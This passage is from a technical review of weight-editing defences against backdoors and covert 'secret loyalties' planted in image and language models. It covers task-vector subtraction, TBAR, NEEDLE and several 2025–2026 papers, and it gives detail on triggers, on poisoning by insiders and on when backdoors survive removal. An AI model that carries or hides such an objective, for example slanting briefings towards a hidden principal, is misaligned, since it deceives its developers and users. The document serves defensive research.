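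Park and Cho could also take the measurements on one family of models and use them to edit another. At half strength, the matrix edit lowered accuracy on the target task by 23.0 points, with losses of 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. At full strength, it lowered target accuracy by 35.2 points, with losses of 4.5 and 6.7. When they continued almost to complete erasure, removing the last eight points of target accuracy also lowered control accuracy by 25 points. A developer removing an ordinary unwanted skill could stop well before that, but a secret loyalty that still operates at a third of its original strength is harder to accept.

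For some pairs of skills, negation may not separate the two at any scale. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tests negation on models that control robots. In one pair, negation reduced success at the target skill to 0% and left success at the control skill at 90%. But only two of the five pairs had any scale that removed one skill and kept the other, and both of those pairs combined skills with clearly different behaviour.

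The same experiments are a reason to choose λ by having the model do the tasks rather than by measuring how well it predicts recorded examples. A different kind of edit raised the prediction loss less than negation did, but it cut the robot's success on the control skill to 0% and left its success on the target skill at 65%.

Small errors in λ matter less, at least with a good vector. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that changing λ by up to 10% from its best value barely affected how often an image backdoor worked.

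### The missing vector

Subtracting the vector, or negation, requires no negative training examples or unlearning procedure, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But to get the vector, someone first has to train a model on the unwanted behaviour, which *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* lists as a hidden drawback of the method. An insider who mixed poison into the post-training data may never have trained a model on the poison alone, so the vector a defender needs may not exist.

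The three-weight example from earlier shows what a substitute can achieve. The suspect was (5, 5, 3) and its clean twin was (5, 3, 1), so the defender needs to subtract d = (0, 2, 2). Suppose the defender doesn't have the twin and has made a substitute vector v = (1, 2, 1). The scale that brings the suspect closest to the twin is

λ = (d · v) / (v · v) = 6/6 = 1

which gives (4, 3, 2). The second weight is now right. The first has lost something useful, and the third still contains half of the implanted change. If c is the cosine similarity between d and v, the distance that remains after the best possible subtraction is

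‖d‖ √(1 − c²)

Here c is 0.87, so even the best λ leaves half of the original distance. With a cosine of 0.5, it would leave 87%. The formula shows that adjusting λ can't correct an error in the vector's direction, though distance in weights is only a rough guide to behaviour.

Each way of building a substitute relies on the defender already knowing something about the hidden behaviour.

| Substitute | What the defender has to know | Tested on |
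|---|---|---|
| Vector of a simple backdoor | That the hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and one that resembles the simple one | Image classifiers |
| Contrastive weight steering | The trait, with examples of it and of its opposite | Language models |
| Training-free vector | The trait, with prompts that make the model itself show it | Language models |
| Reversed similarity changes | The task's class names, with unlabelled examples | Image and audio classifiers |

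Park and Cho's approach, in the last row, relies on comparing images or sounds with text labels, so it does not directly apply to a model that only writes text.

### A simple backdoor as a stand-in

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence called Injection BV Subtraction, where BV stands for backdoor vector. The defender trains one model with a crude backdoor, such as a white square that forces a certain label, and another without it. The defender then subtracts a multiple of the difference between their weights from the suspect model, hoping that the crude backdoor is similar enough to the unknown one for this to weaken it.

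In one test of this defence, the defender merged ten image classifiers from different providers by averaging them. One of the ten contained a backdoor, and the attacker had optimised a small patch against the pretrained model that all ten started from. Without a defence, the patch made the merged model assign the attacker's label to 27% of test images from CIFAR-100 and 84% from a 100-class version of ImageNet. Subtracting the white-square vector at a scale of 0.3 lowered these rates to 21% and 67%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than half a percentage point. At a scale of 0.5, the rates fell to 11% and 51%, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points.

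The defence had a real effect despite using so little knowledge of the attack, but half of the ImageNet attacks still succeeded. The setting was also favourable, because averaging had already reduced the backdoored model's weight in the mixture to a tenth. A developer with one suspect model would face the backdoor at full strength. When the attacker had combined several backdoor vectors into one stronger vector, the defence at 0.3 lowered the success rate on the ImageNet task only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

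Pawlak and colleagues report average cosine similarities between 0.50 and 0.67 for pairs of one optimised patch and one fixed pattern. By the formula above, even subtracting at the best scale would leave 75% to 86% of the distance. Part of that remainder is probably accidental variation with no effect on the backdoor, which may be why the attack weakened more than we would expect from these figures.

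Pawlak and colleagues call the defence assumption-free because it requires no knowledge of the trigger, the target label or the attacker's data. But it does assume that the hidden behaviour shares structure with a white-square backdoor. That is more plausible for patches that exploit weaknesses in the pretrained model than for an arbitrary password in a prompt, which is closer to a fixed pattern. Fixed patterns gave less similar vectors. The tests don't show how well the defence removes them, because fixed patterns had almost stopped working in the ten-model merge before the subtraction. Pawlak and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline and leave language models to future work.

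A proxy vector works best when the fault is generic. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) studies image models trained on corrupted data, and builds its proxy vector from data that the defender corrupts on purpose. When the corruption consists of random wrong labels, proxy vectors made with different random labels point in roughly the same direction, so the defender doesn't need to know which of the original labels were wrong.

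The closest equivalent for a secret loyalty would be to train a copy of the model to covertly serve a made-up principal, then subtract the resulting vector from the suspect model. None of these experiments tested this. Covertness might be common to all such loyalties, while the knowledge of whom to favour would differ. A vector that removed only the covertness could leave a model that is openly loyal, though that would be easier to notice.

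### Training for and against a trait

A defender who suspects a particular trait can train a copy of the model to show it, but fine-tuning changes more than the trait. A model that learns from flattering answers may also pick up their length and tone. Contrastive weight steering, which dates from 2025, tries to cancel these side effects by fine-tuning two copies, one towards the trait and one away from it:

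w = θ(towards) − θ(away)

Suppose that training one copy of the model towards flattery adds 2 units of flattery and 3 of brevity, and that training another copy away from flattery removes 1 unit of flattery and adds 3 of brevity. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 3 units of flattery and no brevity. The model itself generates the training examples, using a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for the trait or its opposite. The trainer deletes this prompt before fine-tuning, so the copies learn to behave that way without it.

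In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared this method with plain task vectors and with their own method. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on three traits: being evil, making things up (hallucination) and flattering the user (sycophancy). They prompted each model to show each trait, and a grader model scored the replies from 0 to 100. To check for damage, they used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. Each table cell gives the trait score, then the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

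| Model and trait | No edit | Plain task vector | Contrastive | Training-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 / 77.1 | 8.6 / 75.9 | 1.6 / 77.2 | 0.5 / 76.7 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 / 77.1 | 26.0 / 75.6 | 3.3 / 0.3 | 1.9 / 78.5 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 / 77.1 | 32.3 / 76.7 | 24.9 / 77.6 | 14.6 / 77.0 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 / 78.5 | 24.5 / 79.7 | 0.0 / 15.7 | 0.2 / 77.6 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 / 78.5 | 33.7 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 74.6 | 0.1 / 72.6 |
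| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 / 78.5 | 10.5 / 79.8 | 5.8 / 80.4 | 3.1 / 78.7 |

The contrastive vectors suppressed every trait more than plain task vectors did, which fits the idea that the second fine-tune cancels irrelevant changes. But in two of the six cases they ruined the model's arithmetic. The Llama model with the hallucination edit solved 0.30% of the arithmetic problems.

Other measures showed little of this damage. In the Qwen model with the evil edit, GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 15.7% while MMLU fell by less than one point, and the grader still gave the model's replies 87 out of 100 for coherence. MMLU only requires choosing an answer, whereas GSM8K requires writing out a solution, so an edit that disrupts long answers could lower GSM8K scores without affecting MMLU. Some of the lost points may also come from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, but a developer still wouldn't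 want to release either model.

The scale probably accounts for part of the damage. Perin and colleagues chose each scale by adding the vector to the model and taking the setting with the highest trait score that kept coherence at 70 or more. They then subtracted the vector at the same scale to remove the trait. Nobody checked the scale against GSM8K, and a smaller one might have removed most of the trait with less damage. The contrastive fine-tunes were also short, so the selected scales multiplied the difference between the two runs, including accidental differences, by 4 to 18.

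More fundamentally, the experiment measures how well an edited model resists a system prompt telling it to be evil or to flatter, rather than whether editing removes an implanted objective. The unedited models had high trait scores because of that prompt, and no one had trained the trait into their weights. Contrastive weight steering may also steer a model away only from the kinds of misalignment that people can recognise, according to the paper that introduced it.

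### Vectors without fine-tuning

The training-free method in the last column of the table converts a steering direction into a change in weights. The steps are:

1. Write 100 prompts that bring out the trait and 100 that suppress it, sample ten replies to each, and discard replies that are incoherent or don't match the prompt's purpose.
2. Average the activations over each group of replies and subtract one average from the other. Scale the result to length 1 and call it s.
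3. Take a weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream, decompose it into singular values σᵢ and input directions vᵢ, and find its average input μ.
4. Form q = Σ ±σᵢvᵢ, choosing each sign so that vᵢ contributes positively to q · μ.
5. Replace W with W − α s qᵀ to suppress the trait.

The edit s qᵀ has the same overall size as W, so α = 0.03 changes W by 3%. For an input x, the edit shifts the matrix's output by −α(q · x) along s. The size of the shift therefore depends on the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token.

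For example, suppose W has singular values 3 and 1 along the two input axes, and the average input is μ = (2, −1). Then q = (3, −1), and q · μ = 7. With α = 0.05, the edit moves the output for the average input by 0.35 away from the trait. It has no effect for the input (1, 3), because q · x = 0, and it moves the output for (−2, 1) by 0.35 towards the trait. Perin and colleagues prove that the direction is right for the average input, but there is no guarantee for unusual inputs. A loyalty that activates only in rare situations could depend on such inputs.

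The method suppressed the trait more than plain task vectors in all six cases and more than the contrastive vectors in four. GSM8K scores stayed within one point of the original or improved in five cases, but fell by 5.9 points for hallucination in Qwen. Ordinary activation steering with a reversed sign was much weaker, leaving Llama's trait scores between 54 and 79.

The effects were smaller on existing tests of each trait. On a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the edit raised Llama's accuracy from 37.6% to 39.2%. On a test of flattery about politics, it lowered Llama's score from 83.5 to 75.3 but left Qwen's at about 80. A subtle political slant in an otherwise ordinary model seems closer to these cases than to a model instructed to be evil.

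The method also depends on making the model show the trait. Concealment training, such as AuditBench's, might prevent that. A defender could instead openly instruct the model to favour a suspected principal, but the resulting vector might represent obedience to that instruction and miss the covert disposition.

Success with one vector doesn't confirm the defender's guess about the trait either, because subtracting a vector for one trait can suppress others. When Perin and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama, its evil score fell from 95 to 26 and its sycophancy score from 92 to 51. In Qwen, the hallucination vector suppressed evil at least as well as the evil vector did. The traits may have something in common, or the vectors may partly encode obedience to a bad system prompt. Such obedience can't be the full explanation, since subtracting Llama's evil vector left its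 hallucination score at 94.

### Subtracting several vectors, or part of one

A defender with a list of possible principals might build a vector for each and subtract them all. This is risky with plain task vectors. Subtracting any one of the three trait vectors left Llama's GSM8K score at 75% or more, but subtracting all three cut it to 33%. The hallucination score was also higher, at 45 compared with 26 after subtracting the hallucination vector alone. The training-free vectors combined much better, and Llama still solved 79% of the problems after all three were subtracted. But subtracting them lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by nine points, and one author's list has roughly 25 high-priority principals, far more than the three vectors tested.

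Another option is to remove the parts of a task vector that belong to other tasks before subtracting it. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) does this for toxicity by comparing the toxic task vector with vectors from other fine-tunes, discarding the components they share and subtracting only the rest. Control accuracy still declined as the scale rose, but more slowly when the comparison included more vectors. The decline was worst with only two vectors.

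A company usually has many fine-tunes of the same base model without hidden objectives, so a developer could compare a suspect model's weight difference with theirs and subtract only the part they don't share. The shared part is probably legitimate. However, an objective that relies on ordinary skills might lie largely in the shared part, and this procedure would then leave it in the model.

*Unmerge* (2026) starts with a model trained jointly on wanted and unwanted examples and tries to split its single task vector in two. The goal is a model equivalent to one trained only on the wanted examples.

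The method uses a fact about how a layer learns. Each training step changes a weight matrix by a multiple of g xᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is an error signal. The total change is therefore

ΔW = g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + g₃x₃ᵀ + …

and every row of ΔW is a combination of inputs that the layer received. *Unmerge* builds the unwanted part from the inputs that the unwanted examples produce. If those all lie along (1, 0) and the useful examples' inputs lie along (0, 1), the first column of ΔW is the unwanted part and the second is the useful part. If both kinds of example produce inputs along (1, 1), the inputs alone can't separate them, and the method has to rely on how the remaining vector behaves on the wanted data.

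*Unmerge* needs a list of the unwanted training examples, but not a separately trained model of the unwanted behaviour. A developer with that list could also train a clean twin, so the method would mainly save computing power. A developer who suspects an insider but has not found the poisoned examples can't use it.

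## Fixed triggers learned together with the task

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can make new examples of the unwanted behaviour instead of searching the training data for the poisoned ones. Researchers have used such examples to remove backdoors that models learned in the same training as a useful task, and the models kept most of what else they had learned. These results are the most encouraging evidence on joint training, though the best of that evidence comes from image classifiers.

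### Weight disentanglement

Whether subtracting a task vector leaves a model's other skills intact depends on weight disentanglement. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) named and formally defined this property in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*.

Suppose each task t has a task vector τₜ and a set of inputs Dₜ, and no input belongs to more than one set. Add the vectors to the starting weights θ₀, each with its own scale αₜ, which can be negative. The model f is weight disentangled if

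f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) for every x in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ₀) for every x in none of the sets

If a disentangled model has one vector for satellite photos and another for handwritten digits, it responds to a satellite photo exactly as if it had only the satellite vector. It responds to a photo of a dog like the original model. A developer could subtract the digit vector to make the model forget digits without changing anything else.

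Real models only approximate this. The disentanglement error measures how much two tasks interfere with each other:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of the two tasks. For a classifier, dist is 1 when the two models choose different labels and 0 when they agree. If adding the digit vector changes the label of 4% of satellite photos, and adding the satellite vector changes the label of 3% of digits, the error is 0.07.

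In the image-text model CLIP, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found little interference between task vectors near the original weights and much more when both vectors were scaled by more than 1. The low interference seems to come from pretraining. When they started from random weights instead, the fine-tuned models averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but a model with all the task vectors added scored 5.5%, about chance.

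*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that disentanglement can also come from how the vectors are made. For example, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a linearised copy of CLIP, whose outputs are a linear function of its weights. Subtracting the resulting vectors lowered average accuracy on the unwanted tasks from 48.4% to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary vectors, and ImageNet accuracy fell by about the same amount with either kind. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) likewise reports less interference after linearised fine-tuning. But an insider's objective enters through whatever training the company normally uses, so the defender has to hope that ordinary training left it separable.

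### Removing a backdoor from an image classifier

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, treated a backdoor and the useful task learned with it as two tasks of this kind. The useful task has clean images as its inputs, and the backdoor has images that contain the trigger. Their method, TBAR (short for "trigger removal by backdoor arithmetic"), works as follows:

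1. Make a forget set of images that contain the trigger, all with the attacker's chosen label.
2. Fine-tune the backdoored model θ(b) on this set to get θ(b+t).
3. Compute the backdoor vector τ = θ(b+t) − θ(b).
4. Subtract a multiple of it from the backdoored model, so that θ(repaired) = θ(b) − ατ, and choose α on held-out images.

The fine-tuning in step 2 reinforces the backdoor. The defender discards the resulting model and keeps only the direction in which the weights moved. The defender needs neither a clean twin nor the original poisoned data.

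For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on three datasets with 3% of the training images poisoned, so the model learned the backdoor and the classification task from the same data. The trigger was a small square of random noise, faint noise over the whole image, or a slight warping of the image. Each forget set had 2,000 images.

The table gives results in percent. The share of the gain kept is the accuracy gain remaining after the subtraction, divided by the gain from the poisoned training.

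| Dataset and trigger | Accuracy before training | After poisoned training | After subtraction | Share of gain kept | Attack success before → after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, square | 61.5 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 71 | 91.4 → 1.3 |
| SUN397, noise | 61.5 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 90 | 99.9 → 0.0 |
| SUN397, warping | 61.5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 89 | 99.6 → 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, square | 62.5 | 88.8 | 85.6 | 88 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
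| CIFAR-100, noise | 62.5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 87 | 100.0 → 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, warping | 62.5 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 96 | 99.7 → 0.0 |
| ImageNet, square | 59.6 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 56 | 93.6 → 2.0 |
| ImageNet, noise | 59.6 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 82 | 99.9 → 0.0 |
| ImageNet, warping | 59.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 77 | 99.9 → 0.0 |

The subtraction cut attack success by about 98% or more in every case. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that, across these and some larger experiments, the repaired models kept 96% of their clean accuracy on average. That figure is somewhat inflated, because CLIP could already classify most of these images before the training. The repaired models kept 82% of the accuracy that the training added on average, and only 56% in the worst case. This measure matters more to a developer, who could always recover the original accuracy by restoring the pretrained model.

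The researchers also checked whether the backdoor vector and the rest of the weight change were disentangled, and found a low error over a wide range of scales. Part of this result follows from the removal, because at full scale the error on clean images compares the backdoored model with the repaired one, and the table already shows that their accuracies are similar. A low error on triggered images is more informative, because it means the useful training barely affects how the model responds to the trigger.

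The backdoor can be separated from the task here because clean and triggered images are distinct sets, as the definition of disentanglement requires. No ordinary photo contains the square of noise, so the model's response to the square can change without affecting the responses the task needs. The attacker also has a reason to keep the sets apart, since a backdoor that affected ordinary images would be easy to notice. Mixing clean images into the forget set worsened the trade-off between removal and accuracy, and making the set larger brought no clear improvement.

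Knowing the real trigger helps a great deal. Pawlak and colleagues used the white-square vector as a stand-in for an unknown patch, and about half of the attacks on their ImageNet task still worked. TBAR used the actual patch against the same type of attack in a different set of merged models, and almost none succeeded afterwards.

In a larger experiment, Abdelraheem and colleagues trained all of CLIP on 500,000 images with captions, 1,500 of them poisoned to make the model associate the trigger with "banana". TBAR cut attack success to below 0.2% for all four attacks on the larger of two models. One of these attacks, BadCLIP, which uses a patch optimised against CLIP, still worked at least 74% of the time after further training on 100,000 clean examples. But the caption training had not improved the model's ImageNet accuracy, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether new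 skills survive removal.

### Borrowed and reconstructed triggers

If a backdoor vector contains only the response to a trigger, subtracting it should also remove the backdoor from other models with the same trigger. To test this, Abdelraheem and colleagues subtracted vectors made with an ImageNet model from the CIFAR-100 and SUN397 models. Attack success fell to about 0.5% or less on the CIFAR-100 models, which had the same triggers and target label. It fell to between 1% and 5% on the SUN397 models, even though they had a different target label.

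However, subtracting the borrowed vectors could remove nearly all of the new skill along with the backdoor. With the noise trigger, accuracy on SUN397 fell from 74.8% to 62.9%, only slightly above the 61.5% from before the training.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. DECREE, an existing detection tool, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model represent every image nearly the same way. The defender adds this pattern to clean images, sees which label the model gives them, and builds a forget set from the images and that label. The reconstruction doesn't have to be perfect. The real trigger kept getting weaker even after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so the researchers raised α for about ten more steps, as long as clean accuracy stayed above a set minimum.

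On the smaller CLIP model, this reduced attack success to below 1% for the square, noise and warping triggers, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1 to 6 points. On the larger model, 15% of attacks with the square trigger still succeeded. The approach could not be used against BadCLIP because DECREE does not detect it.

A clean checkpoint can help reconstruct a trigger. The reconstructed version of another trigger, a faint wave pattern, made both the backdoored model and the clean CLIP model answer "television", so that answer came from an existing bias. The logit that increased most from the clean model to the backdoored one was for "banana", the attacker's real target. With the right label, TBAR cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 5%.

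DECREE can improve a pattern by making many tiny changes to its pixels. Words can't be changed in such small steps, so a text trigger is probably harder to reconstruct. If an objective has no trigger, there is nothing to reconstruct.

### A backdoor that overlaps with refusal

A language model's backdoor often triggers behaviour that is appropriate in other contexts, such as refusing a request. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, studied backdoors that made a model insult the user, refuse harmless requests, or insert a fake secret key into the code it wrote. They trained each behaviour into a Gemma and a Qwen model, each with four billion parameters, and used two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a line stating the current year.

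Their method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger but no clean checkpoint. For each layer, the defender averages the model's activations over its responses to 100 prompts with the trigger, then does the same without the trigger. The difference between the two averages, after a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction b. The simplest way to remove it is to edit every matrix W that writes into the residual stream:

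W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

The edited matrix can no longer write anything along b.

In a Gemma model that insulted users, this edit cut attack success from 100% to 5.5%, so one direction per layer accounted for nearly all of the backdoor. But the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response rose by 14 percentage points, because b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse.

Kim and colleagues found these refusal directions by comparing responses in which the model refused harmful requests with responses in which it complied. They defined the refusal subspace by four directions, which were the average difference and the three directions in which individual pairs of responses varied most around it. In the Gemma models, the insult direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 with the main refusal direction, but 0.40 with the closest direction in the subspace. Harmful responses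 still rose by 12 points when only the main direction was protected.

NEEDLE therefore removes the backdoor using only the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace. If the columns of R are the four refusal directions, all perpendicular and of length 1, this part is

u = b − RRᵀb

and the edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Since b · u = ‖u‖², the new matrix writes nothing along b. Its output along the refusal directions doesn't change, because u is perpendicular to all of them.

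Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer writes (1, 2). The simple edit gives (−0.32, 0.24), which removes the backdoor but changes the refusal signal from 1 to −0.32. The protected edit, with u = (0, 0.8), gives (1, −0.75). This has no component along b, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the refusal signal is still 1.

The protection makes the edit larger. If c is the cosine between b and the refusal subspace, the protected edit is 1/√(1 − c²) times the size of the simple one. At c = 0.4 the protected edit is 9% larger, and at c = 0.86 it is almost twice as large. If b lay entirely inside the subspace, u would be zero and no edit could meet both conditions.

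Editing one layer also changes the inputs to later layers, which can disturb refusal even if each edit is exact. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order and adds a small correction at each one to restore the original refusal signal. With this correction and the full subspace, harmful responses in the Gemma model rose by 6 points instead of 14.

The next table gives attack success after NEEDLE for each behaviour. The cosines come from the models with the "BadMagic" trigger.

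| Behaviour | Gemma (BadMagic, year) | Qwen (BadMagic, year) | Cosine with refusal subspace (Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a key into code | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.19, 0.17 |
| Insulting the user | 3%, 0.5% | 2%, 1% | 0.40, 0.59 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0%, 6.5% | 11.5%, 15.5% | 0.62, 0.86 |

Before the edit, attack success averaged 99% or more in both families. The edit removed the backdoor completely when it had little to do with refusal, and least completely when the backdoor was itself a refusal. Three behaviours are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with removal getting harder as an objective overlaps more with behaviour worth keeping.

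General capabilities fell by less than 1% on average. Harmful responses rose by 4 points in the Gemma models and fell by 4 in the Qwen models, though the fall was due to a 29-point drop in one Qwen model. A simpler defence that used the same knowledge, fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger but have normal answers, left attack success at about 29% in both families. Another fine-tuning defence reduced attack success to 5% in the Gemma models, but lowered their capabilities by 15% and raised harmful responses by 20 points.

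The backdoored models in the table were all trained with LoRA, but NEEDLE also worked on two models trained by updating every weight, reducing attack success from 100% to 5% in one and 2% in the other. So LoRA's limits on how the weights can change don't seem to be the only reason the backdoor depends on a single direction.

These experiments test joint training less thoroughly than the image experiments do. The ordinary examples in the mixtures served mainly to preserve the models' existing behaviour and confine the backdoor to its trigger, and did not teach a new skill that removal might have damaged. Kim and colleagues also assume the trigger is already known, and present NEEDLE as a complement to methods that search for it.

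### Structure shared between backdoors

A defender might not need the trigger if different backdoors rely on the same parts of a model. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained language models with pairs of backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The triggers included nonsense words, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The researchers measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, these changes had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types.

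Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of this similarity may exist only because both backdoors lead to the same kind of answer. The similarity was still useful for removal. They planted a dummy backdoor with their own trigger, using 200 examples, and then trained the model on 200 more to refuse harmful requests that contained this trigger. This also substantially weakened the unknown backdoor, with little effect on the model's general helpfulness. The defender needs to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted, but not the attacker's trigger.

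Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others that cause different behaviours. They studied six language models with backdoors that switched the language, changed the tone, forced capital or lower-case letters, or produced a fixed sentence. To remove one backdoor, they briefly trained the model on text in which the backdoor's trigger was followed by an ordinary continuation.

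In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the one that switched to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed the case of letters. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But removing the other types of backdoor had almost no effect on the ones that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Across the backdoors, removing one suppressed another most when the removal changed the activations of the same components by similar amounts.

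In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a clean Qwen3 8B with versions that had different backdoors. They found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing some of these features also weakened backdoors that had not been used to find them, though it had less effect on one that the researchers had inserted by editing the weights directly.

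The same features can help a developer who is able to retrain the model. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed them during fine-tuning on poisoned data, most backdoors failed to form. In Qwen3 8B, for example, a backdoor for harmful requests succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%. They needed neither the trigger nor a list of poisoned examples. Backdoors that caused refusals were harder to prevent, probably because they overlap with normal safety behaviour, and one backdoor in a smaller Gemma model hardly weakened.

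The parts of the model that these backdoors share may be ones it also uses in ordinary operation. Bouger and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the triggers of language-switching backdoors activated largely the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that normally determine the output language. The model may need a dedicated mechanism to recognise the trigger, but it can use its existing ability to write French. A removal method is safest if it breaks the link between the trigger and that ability without changing the ability itself.

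### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

The useful data in a training mixture can strengthen a backdoor instead of diluting it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples had little effect on their own but created a hidden backdoor once the training data also included similar clean examples.

Clarke and colleagues' explanation, which they offer as a simplified hypothesis, is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The trigger always appears together with the task, so the model could associate the unwanted behaviour with either. Clean examples contain the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, and this contrast teaches the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger. Their language model experiments used small models.

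This affects how a developer should test suspicious data. Such a backdoor depends mostly on i, the weight change from the interaction between the useful and poisoned data. A developer who found the poisoned examples and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them alone would measure only p, the change from the poisoned data. The copy might behave well and lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the data was harmless. Subtracting p from the suspect model would also probably leave the backdoor in place. TBAR should work better, because it starts from the suspect model, where the link between trigger and behaviour already exists. These are inferences, since Clarke and colleagues studied how such backdoors form, not how to remove them.

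Joint training can therefore make a backdoor more reliable, while the extra data weakens the traces that auditors look for, as Minder and colleagues found with the Activation Difference Lens. But clean examples also teach the model not to show the behaviour without the trigger, which keeps the backdoor's inputs separate from those of the useful task. This separation made subtraction work in the image classifiers.

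## Objectives with no trigger that share machinery with useful skills

A backdoor with a fixed trigger acts on different inputs from those of useful work, but a judgment-based objective acts on the same inputs. A model that slants a policy briefing towards a foreign government is answering an ordinary request, using the same knowledge and skills it would use for an honest briefing. Weight disentanglement is defined for tasks with separate inputs, so it gives the defender no assurance here.

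The poisoned training may only have made the model use those abilities differently when the principal's interests are at stake. This change could be small compared with the rest of post-training, and it could affect weights that legitimate training also changed.

### Two behaviours that depend on the same weights

Suppose post-training changed two of a model's weights, by w = (3, 1). For small changes, the strength of each behaviour is roughly a weighted sum:

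skill = a · w

slant = b · w

where a and b show how much each behaviour depends on each weight. The skill is persuasive writing. It depends only on the first weight, so a = (1, 0) and its strength is 3. A defender who subtracts a vector d from the weights lowers the skill by a · d and the slant by b · d.

If the slant depends only on the same weight as the skill, b is also (1, 0). Any d that preserves the skill must then have 0 as its first entry, so it also leaves the slant unchanged. If b is (0.8, 0.6), the two behaviours overlap only partly, and the defender can reduce the slant while preserving the skill by using only the second entry of d.

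| Overlap | Vector subtracted | Its length | Skill left | Slant left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, b = (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete, b = (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Complete, b = (1, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Partial, b = (0.8, 0.6) | (2.4, 1.8) | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Partial, b = (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 5) | 5 | 3 | 0 |

With partial overlap, the shortest subtraction that removes the slant also removes 80% of the skill. Subtracting (0, 5) spares the skill but changes the weights more. As with NEEDLE's protected edit, the subtraction is longer by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between a and b. The factor is 1.67 here and would be 7.1 for a cosine of 0.99. A change that long may have effects quite different from those predicted, because the weighted sums hold only for small changes.

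Each additional skill the defender wants to protect limits which subtractions they can use. If a second useful skill depends only on the second weight, subtracting (0, 5) takes its strength from 1 to −4. With two weights and two skills to protect, no subtraction can remove the slant without changing at least one of the skills. A real model has billions of weights, which gives the defender far more options, but it also has many skills, and the defender can protect only the ones they think to measure. The defender also has to know b, which means finding out what the slant looks like.

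A deliberate loyalty probably doesn't usually share all of its machinery with a useful skill. If the company could have trained a model with the same skill and no slant, then some change to the weights would remove the slant and keep the skill. But that change may be large, and the defender may have no way to find it without the clean model.

### Damage to neighbouring abilities

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in experiments on removing facts and Perl programming from public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. When the unwanted knowledge and harmless skills shared the same weights, deeper edits caused sudden losses of capability and damaged neighbouring tasks. Gentler edits were close to the rounding limit of the stored weights' format, and rewording the question or doing a small fine-tune could still recover the answers.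 Across four experiments, locating the responsible part of the model before editing had no clear advantage over untargeted edits.

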